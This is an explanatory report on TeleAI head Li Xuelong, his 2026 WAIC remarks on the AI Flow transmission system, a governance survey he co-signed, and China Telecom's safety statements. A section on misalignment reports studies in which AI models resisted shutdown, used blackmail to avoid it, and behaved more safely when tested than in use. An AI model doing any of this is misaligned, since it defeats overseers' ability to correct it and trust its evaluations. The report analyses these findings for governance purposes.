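# Li Xuelong on AI safety and governance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference

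## Li Xuelong, China Telecom and the Shanghai conference

Li Xuelong (李学龙, usually Xuelong Li in English) is a Chinese computer scientist who heads TeleAI, the AI research institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom. In July 2026 he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. WAIC is an annual trade fair where China also presents its positions on AI governance (the laws, standards, company practices and technical measures meant to keep AI systems safe and accountable). The public record of Li's remarks is small, so it is hard to establish what he has said there about the safety and governance of large models (大模型, the usual Chinese term for large general-purpose AI models). Press reports of the July 2026 speech concern a technology for sending video and sound over weak connections. No known report has him speaking about governance at the conference in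 2024 or 2025. A research survey of AI governance that he signed in 2025 and his employer's statements are also relevant, but neither is a statement of Li's own opinion.

### Career and titles

Li works on pattern recognition and computer vision, the branch of AI that gets machines to sort and recognise images, video and other data. He earned his bachelor's degree and doctorate at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) between 1994 and 2002, according to his CV on USTC's website. He then taught in Britain, for one year at Ulster University and five at the University of London. In 2009 he joined an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Xi'an, where he became deputy director in 2015. From 2018 to 2023 he was a professor at Northwestern Polytechnical University, also in Xi'an, which hosts his faculty page, *Xuelong Li, Professor*.

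He came to China Telecom from academia with a technical record. The 22 papers from 2022 onwards on his CV are mostly about clustering, graph neural networks and video analysis. Judging by their titles, none is about the governance of large models. His CV also lists public positions, as a deputy to a people's congress and vice-chair of a provincial science association.

Citations shorten his name to "X. Li", a form he shares with a great many Chinese researchers, so his China Telecom titles are the safest way to tell him from a namesake. The CV dates his posts as chief technology officer (CTO) and chief scientist to 2023, and he has directed TeleAI since 2024. TeleAI used all three titles in a press release of July 2025, PR Newswire's *AI Flow by TeleAI Recognized as a Breakthrough Framework for AI Deployment* (2025). A year later the IT Times reporters 钱 and 郝 (2026), in *解码中国电信AI范式革命*, called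 him only president of TeleAI. ("President" and "director" both translate the same Chinese title, 院长.)

He had probably kept the other job. In November 2026, *中国电信人工智能研究院TeleAI进军安防市场* (网易智能, 2026), by the technology desk of the portal NetEase, still listed him as CTO of the group and president of the institute. Neither of the 2026 reports uses the title "chief scientist", and it is unclear whether he still holds it. Chief engineer is a different post at China Telecom. The group revived it in June 2026 for Shao Xinhua, as the trade reporter 吴 (2026) noted in *独家：中国电信集团总工程师由邵新华担任 时隔多年又设立这一岗位*.

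### TeleAI and its state owner

TeleAI builds AI models and communication systems. In December 2024 it introduced a video-generation model for short dramas and films. *China Telecom Launches AI-Powered Video Generation Model* (Sun, 2024) describes it as the first that a Chinese state-owned enterprise had developed fully in-house. In July 2025 TeleAI released a small open model that uses only some of its parameters to answer easy requests. That model is part of AI Flow (智传网), a system for sending compact, model-readable tokens over a network. Li presented AI Flow at WAIC in 2026.

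In the July 2025 press release, TeleAI listed its research areas as AI governance, AI Flow, intelligent optoelectronics and AI agents. Governance comes first, but the list is in the standard closing paragraph of a release that is otherwise about AI Flow. It shows that the institute officially counts governance among its research areas, but it doesn't show how many people work on it or what Li thinks about it.

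China Telecom also has a separate AI company, whose chairman and general manager is He Zhongjiang. He Zhongjiang and Li are easy to confuse because both spoke at the same China Telecom forum in July 2026, where He Zhongjiang presented an AI agent called TeleAgent. He Zhongjiang, not Li, gave assurances there that the agent was safe and reliable, which 钱 and 郝 reported alongside Li's talk.

The parent group is a central state-owned enterprise (央企), owned by China's central government. GSMA's *China Telecom*, a case study from the mobile industry's trade body, describes the company as a "large state-owned communication backbone enterprise" founded in 2000. The State Council, China's cabinet, exercises ownership of such groups through its asset commission, and the Communist Party's Central Organization Department chooses the top leaders of the largest ones. The group fills lower posts itself.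 In August 2026 it named two new vice-presidents of TeleAI in an internal document, as 吴 (2026) reported in *独家：中国电信两个产业研究院新增副院长 都是技术骨干人才*.

Leaders of central enterprises are expected to carry out national policy, and they say openly that they do. Ke Ruiwen, China Telecom's chairman, told an industry conference in Guangzhou on 4 December 2026 that the company was implementing Xi Jinping's instructions and had a mission to build China's strength in networks, science and digital technology and to protect network security (辛, 2026, *中国电信柯瑞文：智云筑基 智惠新程*). An English-language company profile in China Daily (2025) lists nearly the same aims: "cyber power", "Digital China" and cybersecurity.

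This affects how much a speech by one of the group's executives can reveal. Li may well agree with all of the government's AI policy, but if he repeats it in Shanghai, he is doing what his post requires, and a listener learns little about his own views. A remark that went beyond the official position, or stated a technical worry in his own terms, would be much better evidence of them.

### How the conference works

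WAIC met for the ninth time in July 2026. Central ministries and the Shanghai city government jointly host it, and since 2024 it has also served as a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". The name covers several quite different events.

The opening ceremony and the main forum are the conference's top events. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, treats the main forum as an extension of the ceremony and ranks it, with two plenary sessions, as the most authoritative part of the 2025 programme. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading institutions with government backing, organised one of those plenaries, on development and safety. The conference also included a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations.

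Below these came more than 100 smaller forums. Concordia AI counted 16 on safety and governance in 2025, against 15 the year before.

Companies also hold forums, where they choose the subject and can put their own executives on stage. China Telecom held one on 5 July 2024, where the head of its cloud business talked about computing centres, according to the cloud business's own report (天翼云, 2024). It held another on 18 July 2026, where Ke gave the main speech, He Zhongjiang presented TeleAgent, the company launched an investment fund, and Li explained AI Flow. This setting partly explains why Li's reported remarks are about a product. It also means that we cannot infer that Li took part in a governance session from the fact that he spoke at WAIC.

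Samm Sacks of New America, who attended in 2026, wrote about the conference in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The leaders spoke in a building across the street from the crowded expo hall. She wrote that officials and academics chose their words carefully there, and that companies would interpret those words as guidance. At the smaller forums she went to, speakers asked more concrete questions, including whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal.

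On the official side, the conference has produced a document or an institution every year since 2024. Premier Li Qiang opened it in July 2024 under the theme "Governing AI for Good and for All", Gong (2024) reported in *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC*. The conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance that year. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) summarizes the declaration as committing its supporters to work together on development and security, consult on governance and share the benefits.

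The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 is more specific, with 13 proposals that include risk assessments, shared platforms for safety testing that countries would mutually recognise, a framework for sharing information about threats, and more research into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect, since the organisers issued it in WAIC's name instead of the central government's and identified no body to carry it out. Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that year but gave few details.

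By July 2026, governments had established the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, by signing its founding agreement. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and the conference issued a Chair's Statement. In DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interpreted the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She wanted to see more countries join before she believed in it.

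Xi's own appearance on 17 July was the larger event, because he had previously given his fullest speeches on AI in closed Politburo sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", as the English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts it in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies highlighted a stronger phrase, "loss of control" (失控), which does not appear in that summary. It probably refers to the risk of AI systems going wrong in ways people cannot stop. She wrote in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known use of the idea for AI specifically. She was not convinced that China's leaders share the international AI safety community's worry that a system might pursue goals its makers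 never intended.

Some Chinese scientists had spoken more plainly. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned the main forum in 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI took note partly because he had not spoken publicly on the subject before. So observers watch for senior figures who discuss AI safety at WAIC for the first time, at least on the main stage. A similar remark by Li at a company forum could more easily have gone unreported, so the lack of reports about him in 2024 and 2025 is only weak evidence that he made none.

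### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) can mean either safety, the prevention of accidents and harm, or security, protection from attack. Ke used it on 18 July 2026 when he promised to "打造安全可控的AI产品服务", according to the text in 紫牛新闻's *中国电信柯瑞文：星辰共生 智惠伙伴* (2026). The phrase means "build controllable AI products and services" that are also anquan, which a translator could correctly render as "safe" or "secure". To an English reader, "safe" will suggest a chatbot that does no harm, and "secure" a system that hackers cannot break into. The context favours "secure", since Ke went on to describe an agent that checks software code for security flaws.

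The choice between "safety" and "security" can change what a speaker seems to be talking about, as it does for Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At WAIC in 2024 he complained that only 1 percent of investment went to this work, which China Daily mostly called "AI security". At the same conference he proposed that protective measures should advance in step with capabilities, which Concordia AI calls a law for "AI safety". Someone who read only the China Daily version might think he specialises in cyber defence.

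Official translators often avoid choosing between "safe" and "secure" by printing both. In its account of Xi's speech, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses "secure and controllable" for AI in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. "Controllable" (可控) is also ambiguous. As Arcesati pointed out, it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as to keeping a machine under human control.

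"Security" in an English headline about Li may also refer to 安防, the trade term for guarding places and people with cameras, alarms and patrols, which shares its first character with anquan. Li has a long-standing interest in this field. In 2022 he published an article on what he calls "Vicinagearth Security" (临地安防), and according to USTC he chairs a learned society for it in Shaanxi province. The equipment TeleAI showed for this field in November 2026 was a terminal for sending surveillance video from oil platforms, borders and remote pumping stations. A remark by Li should therefore be counted as being about the safety of large models only if the context shows whether the danger is an intruder, leaked data or the model's own behaviour.

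## What Li is reported to have said, and how the press covered it

Li's known remarks at WAIC all date from July 2026 and concern AI Flow. The IT Times, the state broadcaster CCTV and the state news agency Xinhua carried them. None of the three reported him naming a risk of large models, assigning duties to state-owned enterprises or telecom operators, or calling for standards or international cooperation.

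### 2024 and 2025

The lack of any report of Li from 2024 is slightly surprising, because China Telecom formally unveiled TeleAI at WAIC that year, and the head of a new institute would normally speak at its unveiling. The institute's deputy head, Chen Yin, recalled the unveiling in *WAIC2026* (2026), a report on the telecom trade site C114通信网.

But the existing accounts were unlikely to include them. 天翼云 focused on the cloud business's part in that year's company forum, and its follow-up article, *国云焕新 打出智算“组合拳”* (2024), again featured the cloud business's chairman. *Telecom carriers fuel artificial intelligence boom* (Zhu, 2025) covered all three big state operators in one short article. Its coverage of China Telecom was limited to a new investment alliance and some customer numbers, and it quoted nobody from the company.

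### The remarks of July 2026

In his talk at China Telecom's forum on 18 July, Li said the advantage of AI Flow is that it lets people "make phone calls with the bandwidth of a text message" and "send video with the bandwidth of a phone call". 钱 and 郝 quoted his original Chinese in the IT Times: "用发短信的带宽打电话，用打电话的带宽传视频".

Qian and Hao also paraphrased some of Li's theory, writing that for nearly 80 years engineers have treated the symbols in a message, its meaning and its practical effect as separate problems. Li's view is that "计算不过是被折叠的通信", or "computation is only folded communication". He probably means that the more a receiver can work out for itself, the less anyone has to send it. He also holds that large models of the same family have the same 信容, an unusual term that the reporters gloss as "information capacity", even when their sizes differ. Larger models normally store more, so whether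 he is right depends on how he defines the term, and the newspaper gave only the gloss. This is the most general thing he is known to have said about large models at WAIC, and it concerns efficiency.

On 20 July, the closing day, CCTV's *以计算换带宽 中国“智传网”获全球AI大奖* (朱, 孙 and 郝, 2026) quoted Li directly. He used almost the same line, except that in this version people "scroll through videos" (刷视频) with the bandwidth of a phone call. He added that in an emergency the system could send live pictures of the scene, and that this won precious time for rescuers ("给抢险救援争取了黄金时间"). The reporters did not say where or when they interviewed him.

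Xinhua only paraphrased Li. According to its report datelined 21 July, *“人工智能+信息通信”如何赋能千行百业* (陈, 2026), Li explained that AI Flow turns a "比特流" (stream of bits) into a "词元流" (stream of tokens), so a limited link can carry more of the information that matters. His examples were industrial inspection, emergency response and public services, where remote work has to be "低时延、高可靠" (low-latency and highly reliable). The Beijing portal 千龙网 (2026) reprinted the report on 23 July, so a search for Li's remarks will return the same paraphrase more than once.

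Li came closest to the subject of safety when he spoke about rescue and reliability. The word anquan does not appear in any of these remarks. In his examples, AI is the remedy for dangers such as a flood or a weak connection. No reporter describes him discussing how the AI itself might fail.

### How AI Flow works, and whether its figures agree

AI Flow uses a method called "generative transmission", which puts an AI model at each end of the connection. The sender's model turns an image, speech or a video into tokens that hold its meaning, its main features and the conditions for rebuilding it. The network carries only these tokens, and the receiver's model uses them to generate the picture or sound again to suit the task. Ordinary video transmission instead compresses the picture, sends the result as bits and decompresses it at the other end. C114通信网 describes AI Flow's approach as "以计算换带宽",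 trading computation for bandwidth. TeleAI makes the models in several sizes, for small devices, nearby servers and the cloud. They all represent information in the same way, so one model can continue a task that another has started.

The main figures are consistent with each other. According to CCTV, a 1080p video needs about 3.6 megabits per second (Mbps) by ordinary means and under 100 kilobits per second (kbps) with AI Flow. Dividing 100 by 3,600 gives 2.8 percent, which fits the 3 percent that both 钱 and 郝 and Xinhua reported from a live demonstration. The newspaper's figure for music is also plausible. AI Flow sent a piece of music at 0.266 kbps, supposedly a five-hundredth of what a conventional system uses. That puts the conventional system at 133 kbps, an ordinary rate for compressed music.

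Two other figures in 钱 and 郝 are harder to reconcile with the rest. During a flood-relief operation, they wrote, AI Flow returned steady 720p video over a link of only 110 kbps. A 720p frame has fewer than half the pixels of a 1080p frame, so one would expect the video to need less than 100 kbps. Perhaps the link's capacity was 110 kbps and the video used only part of it, or perhaps footage of moving water is harder to encode. They also reported that a stored video shrinks to a fourteenth of its size, or about 7 percent. If the system stores only the tokens it would otherwise send, one would expect closer to 3 percent. There may be a good explanation for both figures, but the newspaper did not give one.

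The comparison is also incomplete. Nobody reported which compression standard was used for the 3.6 Mbps figure. Newer standards need far fewer bits than older ones for the same picture, so the saving depends heavily on which one TeleAI chose. Nor did anyone report what hardware or how much electricity the receiving end needs, which a buyer would want to know if AI Flow trades computation for bandwidth.

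A 1080p video at 24 frames per second, the rate in China Telecom's example, contains about 50 million pixels a second. At 100 kbps, that leaves one bit for every 500 pixels, where ordinary compression would use roughly 36. The receiving model therefore has to fill in much of the detail from what it learned in training, and that detail can look right but be wrong. Ordinary compression loses detail too, but mostly by blurring the picture or breaking it into blocks, which a viewer can see. A convincing but wrong detail may not matter in a music video, but it could matter a great deal to a rescuer looking for people on a roof or an engineer checking a pipe for cracks, which are close to the uses Li recommends.

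钱 and 郝 wrote that the rebuilt video looked almost the same as the original, as did Xinhua, which is evidence of its visual quality. C114通信网 went further and credited AI Flow with protecting the "完整性" (completeness or integrity) of information under extreme conditions, but cited no test to support this. Obvious safety questions for the head of TeleAI would be how often the system invents something and whether the viewer gets any warning, but none of these reports mentions anyone asking him.

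### The award and the coverage

AI Flow was in the news because on 17 July the organisers had given it one of the conference's SAIL awards, their highest honour. SAIL stands for the judging criteria, Superior, Applicative, Innovative and Leading. Safety is not among them, at least by name. AI Flow won under "Applicative". Neither CCTV nor 钱 and 郝 mentioned the category, and CCTV's headline called the award a "全球AI大奖" (global AI prize).

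Shangguan (上观新闻), a Shanghai news site, also reported the award. The finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) carries its article under the title *构建“端—边—云”一体化智能传输体系 智传网“网”住SAIL大奖* (2026). The five main outlets compare as follows.

| Outlet | Date in July 2026 | What it has from Li | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C114通信网 | 17 | Nothing; paraphrases Chen Yin | No credit |
| Shangguan, on 东方财富网 | 18 | Nothing; quotes Chen Yin | No credit |
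| IT Times, by 钱 and 郝 | 19 | One direct quotation, some theory | China Telecom |
| CCTV | 20 | One direct quotation | No separate credit |
| Xinhua | 21 | One paraphrase | The reporter's own |

The C114 and Shangguan articles share whole paragraphs almost word for word, including the praise for the technology's "forward-looking" design. Both also call Li chief scientist, so he probably still held that title in July 2026. Only the Shangguan article includes Chen Yin's statement that TeleAI, as the first AI institute at a central state-owned enterprise, has a national mission to "抢占国际科技竞争制高点", or seize the high ground in international technological competition. This statement describes a state enterprise's duty, and it should be attributed to Chen rather than Li.

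Two reports from China Telecom's exhibition stand on 19 July are even more alike. 李 (2026), in *算力调度、智能传输、星辰大模型*, appeared on the portal China.com at 10:17, under "business bulletins". That afternoon TechWeb's *直击WAIC 2026中国电信展台，斩获大奖的智传网是何来头？* (2026) ran the same text under a new headline. The text does not mention Li. It opens with the question of how an emergency service can send pictures at only 9.6 kbps and says the stand will provide the answer, but it never returns to that figure. The lowest rate it later gives for video is just under 100 kbps, about ten times as much.

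Such overlaps suggest that China Telecom supplied much of the text, although none of the outlets says so. Xinhua may have used this text too. Its reporter took photographs in the exhibition hall and talked to staff from other companies, but the agency's explanation of how AI Flow encodes and rebuilds a message matches the one in the IT Times almost phrase for phrase. Or Xinhua may have borrowed from the newspaper, which published two days earlier. Either way, the 3 percent in both reports is better treated as one figure from one demonstration.

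The line about text messages and phone calls has the same problem. It is the only quotation from Li that recurs, appearing in the IT Times and on CCTV. But C114通信网 printed a version of it as a plain product description on the evening of 17 July, the day before his talk, and Shangguan did the same early the next morning. Li leads the team and may well have invented the line, but by the time he said it on stage it was also advertising copy, so it is very little evidence of how he thinks. "Computation is only folded communication" is better evidence, because it is an odd and specific idea and 钱 and 郝 attribute it to him alone.

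No reporter questioned any of the claims or quoted an independent engineer on AI Flow. The only outside source in the Xinhua report is the head of GSMA's Greater China office, who spoke about Chinese companies in general. 钱 and 郝 assured readers that the figures came from real use in extreme environments, not laboratory theory, but did not say where or when the flood-relief operation took place.

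Much of the coverage was about industrial policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had just published a plan for combining AI with telecommunications by 2028, and CCTV ended its report on AI Flow with the plan's targets. Xinhua put the policy's name, "人工智能+信息通信" (AI plus information and communications), in its headline, and Chen Yin said that AI Flow served the same goal. Reporters covering that story would ask what a technology can do for industry and have little reason to ask its inventor about loss of control.

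CCTV covered governance at the conference but quoted people other than Li on it. *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026) quoted the law professor Zhang Linghan, who called AI safety a problem for all of humanity, and Carme Artigas, a former co-chair of the UN's advisory body on AI. *国际嘉宾热议AI治理* (2026) quoted foreign guests, including Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley. These were governance specialists, and most of those in the first report were speaking at governance forums.

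So the coverage is good evidence of what Li was willing to promote in public and what his employer wanted people to hear, but poor evidence that he has no worries about large models, because the press kept only a few sentences of his talk and CCTV left out the questions it asked him. A fuller text could change this assessment. 紫牛新闻 published Ke Ruiwen's speech at the same forum at length, and that speech does deal with AI risks and governance, but no comparable text of Li's talk is known.

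## The survey of AI governance that Li signed in 2025

In August 2025, a few weeks after that year's WAIC, a team led from TeleAI posted a long research survey of AI governance, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao et al., 2025). The survey is meant to cover the whole field, from doctored images that fool a classifier to compensation funds for people harmed by AI. It is the fullest text on the subject known to carry Li's name. Li is the last of 67 authors and one of two corresponding authors, who deal with the journal and answer for the paper as a whole.

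The team has since revised the survey for the journal *Science China Information Sciences* and changed some of the definitions. The new version counts papers up to the end of 2025, so the team probably finished it in 2026.

### Scope and sources

Jiang and colleagues define AI governance as "the rules, practices, and technologies that guide the development and deployment of AI", with the aim of keeping AI ethical, lawful and useful to society. The definition is broad enough to cover filters that clean up suspicious inputs as well as laws, which helps explain why so much of the survey is about engineering.

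Jiang and colleagues report that researchers had published more than 8,000 papers on AI governance by the end of 2025. Their own survey draws on "over 300 references", at most about 4 percent of that total. They call it a systematic review. In medicine, researchers who use that term commit to stating which databases they searched, what search terms they used, and why they kept or dropped each paper. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they chose their references, so when they report a gap in the research, it is hard to know how thoroughly they looked for work that might fill it.

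Some of the survey's citations are odd. The reference list of an earlier version includes a paper on measuring the roughness of a road from a vehicle's vibration. In the revised introduction, Li and the co-authors warn that AI can produce wrong diagnoses that endanger patients' lives, but they cite a 2020 paper called "Artificial intelligence-enabled rapid diagnosis of patients with covid-19", whose title suggests that AI helped with diagnosis. Slips like these are common in very long reference lists, and the main arguments don't depend on them, but they suggest that none of the 67 authors, including Li, checked every reference.

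### Three kinds of risk

Jiang and colleagues divide governance into intrinsic security, derivative security and ethical security.

Intrinsic security concerns whether the model itself behaves reliably, stably and transparently without outside safeguards. It covers resistance to deliberate attack, robustness to unfamiliar data, interpretability and hallucination (fluent but false output, such as a made-up citation).

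Derivative security concerns harm to people outside the system that arises when a model interacts with real users and data. It includes privacy, bias and misuse. For example, researchers have extracted passages of training data, including personal information, word for word from language models, and larger models were more vulnerable.

Ethical security covers rights, legal duties, accountability and the effects of AI on jobs and wages. Changing a single model cannot fix problems in these areas. The clearest example is the survey's "responsibility gap", in which an AI system contributes to a bad decision and the designers, developers, deploying organisation and user all blame each other or the algorithm.

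An earlier version called this last class "social ethics". The authors defend the new name by saying that they do not mean to equate ethics with cybersecurity, but think that failures of rights, responsibility and trust can make institutions insecure. This is a stretch in English, but it makes more sense if "security" stands for the broader Chinese term anquan. The same is true of treating hallucination as a security problem, since a chatbot can make something up without any intruder.

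The revision also changed the distinction between intrinsic and derivative risks. The survey originally stated that derivative risks arise "not from AI models themselves" but from their use. That did not fit its privacy example, because a phone number that a model has memorised is stored in its parameters. The revision recognises the parameters and the training data as possible causes, and classifies a risk by where the harm appears. This is easier to defend but less useful to an engineer who wants to know what to fix.

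The earlier version also blurs the difference between an accident and an attack. As an example of attackers "poisoning" training data with discriminatory patterns, it cites Amazon's recruitment algorithm, which marked down women after learning from mostly male CVs. But it also says the algorithm learned to do this from the company's data, and it identifies no attacker. The distinction matters because better protection against intruders would not have helped the women who applied.

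### Gaps in defences, tests and rules

The survey's main technical finding is that defences generalise badly. Developers tend to tune a defence to one kind of attack, and Jiang and colleagues find that it then often fails against others. Some attackers know everything about a model, including its parameters, while others can only send it inputs and study the outputs. Some word their requests to get past a chatbot's safety rules, and some plant a hidden trigger during training. Defences are especially likely to fail against unfamiliar methods in models that handle both images and text, where two inputs that are harmless alone can be unsafe together. Deepfake detectors also generalise badly to new generators.

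Protective measures also have drawbacks. Adding noise during training makes it harder to recover anyone's personal data from a model, but it also makes the model perform worse. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces false answers, but someone has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. The revised text sensibly argues that compromise is unavoidable, despite the title's promise never to compromise, and that developers should write down which trade-offs they accept for each use.

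One of the survey's examples is "generative transmission systems", which include Li's own AI Flow. According to the survey, these systems have to balance bandwidth, computation, memory reuse, performance on weak networks and "perceptual quality", which is about how good the picture looks. The list has no separate entry for whether the picture is true to the scene, which is surprising because the survey has a whole section on hallucination.

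The survey objects that most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with fixed answers, while users, data and attackers keep changing. It also describes many as Western-centric, including two widely used tests for bias. It recommends treating a good score as one piece of evidence among several, and repeating the tests whenever developers update the model, change its instructions or offer it to a new group of users. It also calls for testing several risks at once, because fixing one can worsen another. In the survey's example, high average accuracy should not be enough to approve an AI assistant that helps decide which patients need care first. The hospital would also need to know how the assistant performs for different groups of patients, what it does when it is unsure, and who takes over then.

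The third gap is in regulation, where countries impose inconsistent requirements and often leave it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Jiang and colleagues trace all three gaps to developers' and regulators' habit of treating governance as an afterthought. This explains the weak testing better than it explains the other two gaps. Even if governance came first, attackers would still invent new methods after a product's release, and countries would still disagree about the law.

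### Standards and international coordination

Jiang and colleagues would accept benchmark scores as a minimum requirement for entry in industry standards. They also want the standards to state how far performance may drop on unfamiliar data, how poorly the system may perform for the group it serves worst, how much private data it may leak and what the company must do after an incident. They say systems should keep detailed logs, like the data in an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.

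Independent auditors would check high-risk systems, and governments could require a licence before anyone deploys them. Because auditors can be captured by the companies they inspect, the survey proposes supervising them and punishing false reports. It also suggests no-fault compensation, modelled on schemes for workplace injuries, so that victims would not have to prove who was at fault. These proposals are firmer than anything in the reports of Li's speeches, but most are familiar from the wider literature, and the survey does not estimate their cost.

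The authors prefer "modular" international regulation to a single global rulebook. Countries would share some principles, such as risk classification, human oversight and monitoring after release, and adapt the rest to local conditions. The authors do not name a body to coordinate this. In an earlier version, they contrasted the EU's emphasis on individual rights with the "collective interests" that some Asian jurisdictions put first, and hoped to "harmonize global standards". Neither phrase appears in the revised passage.

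The modular approach fits Chinese policy. In July 2026 China's cyberspace regulator issued an initiative on AI agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina. But the approach is not distinctively Chinese, since anyone who doubts that the world will agree on one AI law could arrive at it. The survey's examples of accountability standards come from the EU and Singapore, which is slightly unexpected for a paper led from a Chinese state-owned company.

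### Misalignment and loss of control

None of the ten topics in the three classes is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend or escapes human control. In the abstract, "misalignment" refers to the habit of leaving governance until last. Jiang and colleagues mention misaligned and deceptive behaviour by models only in passing, in their discussion of interpretability, where they note that methods for tracing an output to its causes do not handle misaligned behaviour well. They do discuss training models on human feedback, but mainly as a defence against jailbreaks and toxic output.

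They also assume that people can switch a system off. The revised version refers to governance bodies with the power to "approve, restrict, or halt deployment", but does not address whether a system might resist their orders.

Other Chinese researchers did cover this question, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a government research institute. Its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. In a staged scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of runs to avoid being shut down. These were artificial tests of models that are now old, but the blackmail result was in the news by early June 2025, two months before the survey first appeared. The survey could have included it then, and certainly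 in the revision.

CAICT also cites research in which models with strong reasoning or memory behaved more safely when tested than in ordinary use. This finding would make the survey's case against benchmarks much stronger. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure of tests to changes in the world around the model, and they recommend more realistic scenarios and repeated testing. If a model can recognise a test, repeating it may only produce the same good behaviour. Realistic scenarios and monitoring after release would probably help more.

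It is unclear why they left so much out. The format may be part of the reason. The survey covers attacks, defences and benchmarks topic by topic, and loss of control fits this layout badly because it had far fewer standard tests than hallucination, for which an earlier version lists 23 benchmarks. Or the authors may have thought the risk was too remote.

### Xi's terms and the official vocabulary

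In his July 2026 speech at WAIC, Xi Jinping spoke of AI's 内生和衍生风险. DigiChina translates this as "inherent and secondary risks", but "intrinsic and derivative" would be equally good, so he was probably using the same pair of terms as the survey. CAICT had used them in January, when it sorted AI risks into 内生安全 and 衍生安全. CAICT's categories partly overlap with the survey's.

| Risk | Jiang and colleagues | CAICT |
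|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Intrinsic | Inherent (内生) |
| Models too opaque to inspect | Intrinsic | Inherent |
| Jailbreaks | Intrinsic | Inherent |
| Misuse | Derivative | Derivative (衍生) |
| Discriminatory decisions | Derivative | Derivative |
| Job losses | Ethical | Derivative |
| Resisting shutdown, deceiving testers | No class of its own | Inherent |

CAICT has no third class and puts jobs and ethics under derivative risks. The last row of the table matters more for interpreting Xi. Rebecca Arcesati suggested in DigiChina that his phrase might be a sign of concern about safety flaws in the design of models. But "inherent risk" can refer to a model getting its facts wrong, as in the survey, or resisting being switched off, as in CAICT's report. Xi used the phrase "loss of control" in the same speech, which makes CAICT's broader meaning somewhat more likely, though the words "inherent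 risk" alone don't show which he meant.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group paid more attention to the phrase's placement. She wrote in DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She thinks Chinese leaders have begun to take the safety of the underlying models more seriously as those models approach the frontier, though she does not rule out opportunism.

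The survey came first, followed by CAICT's report and then Xi's speech, but there is no evidence that Li's team supplied the vocabulary they share. All three could have taken the terms from earlier Chinese work on technology risk. CAICT's acknowledgements list China Mobile and China Unicom but not China Telecom, although they end with "and others".

### How much of the survey is Li's

Thirteen of the 67 authors list TeleAI as an affiliation. The rest work at Tsinghua, Peking University, Alibaba, Ant Group and about two dozen other institutions, including universities in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. The first author, Yuchu Jiang, did the work as an intern at TeleAI. Jiang and four others are listed as equal contributors. Li is not one of them, so he probably did not write much of the text.

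Li is still responsible for the survey. In this field the last author listed is usually the senior researcher who directed the work, and the survey gives Li and his TeleAI colleague Jian Zhao as the contacts for questions. It is therefore fair to say that Li has endorsed its general position that developers should build governance in from the start, that a benchmark score should never count as permanent permission to deploy, and that high-risk systems need independent audits. These are the authors' own judgments, but the results for particular defences and detectors come from the researchers who tested them. Li may know some of those results only from the survey's draft.

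Even the survey's general position may come partly from its anonymous reviewers. The revised version acknowledges them, and its explanation of why ethics counts as "security" reads like a reply to one of them.

The survey's omissions are much weaker evidence about Li. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University is third from last on the author list. In September 2024, according to CAICT, he joined Yoshua Bengio and other scientists in signing a statement in Venice that called for a global effort against catastrophic risks from AI. Nothing in the survey shows that Zhang worried about such risks, and it could equally leave out Li's views on them.

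## What China Telecom says state-owned operators should do

China Telecom's leaders have said much more about AI safety than Li has in the known reports of his talks, but they mostly made promises for their own company and did not set out a general duty for state-owned operators. The chairman, Ke Ruiwen, gave the fullest statement in a speech on 18 July 2026 at the WAIC forum where Li explained AI Flow. In the text published by 紫牛新闻, security is the third of five topics, after research and sales and before data centres and internal reform.

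### Ke Ruiwen's promises

Ke called security an inherent requirement (内生要求) of China Telecom's products and promised to protect its AI services wherever they are used. As an example, he cited the agent that checks software for flaws inside the programmer's own tools before the software goes live. Because China Telecom runs networks, data centres and models, keeping the promise would also require other measures. The company would have to keep customers who share a data centre out of each other's files, test its own models against attacks before selling them, and limit what an agent can do with a user's accounts.

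Supervising agents at TeleAgent's scale will be hard. According to Ke, it had more than 300,000 registered users on launch day and processed over 200 billion tokens a day. That is roughly 670,000 tokens per user a day, more than anyone could read, so software would have to do most of the checking. Ke did not say who at China Telecom can hold back a product that fails.

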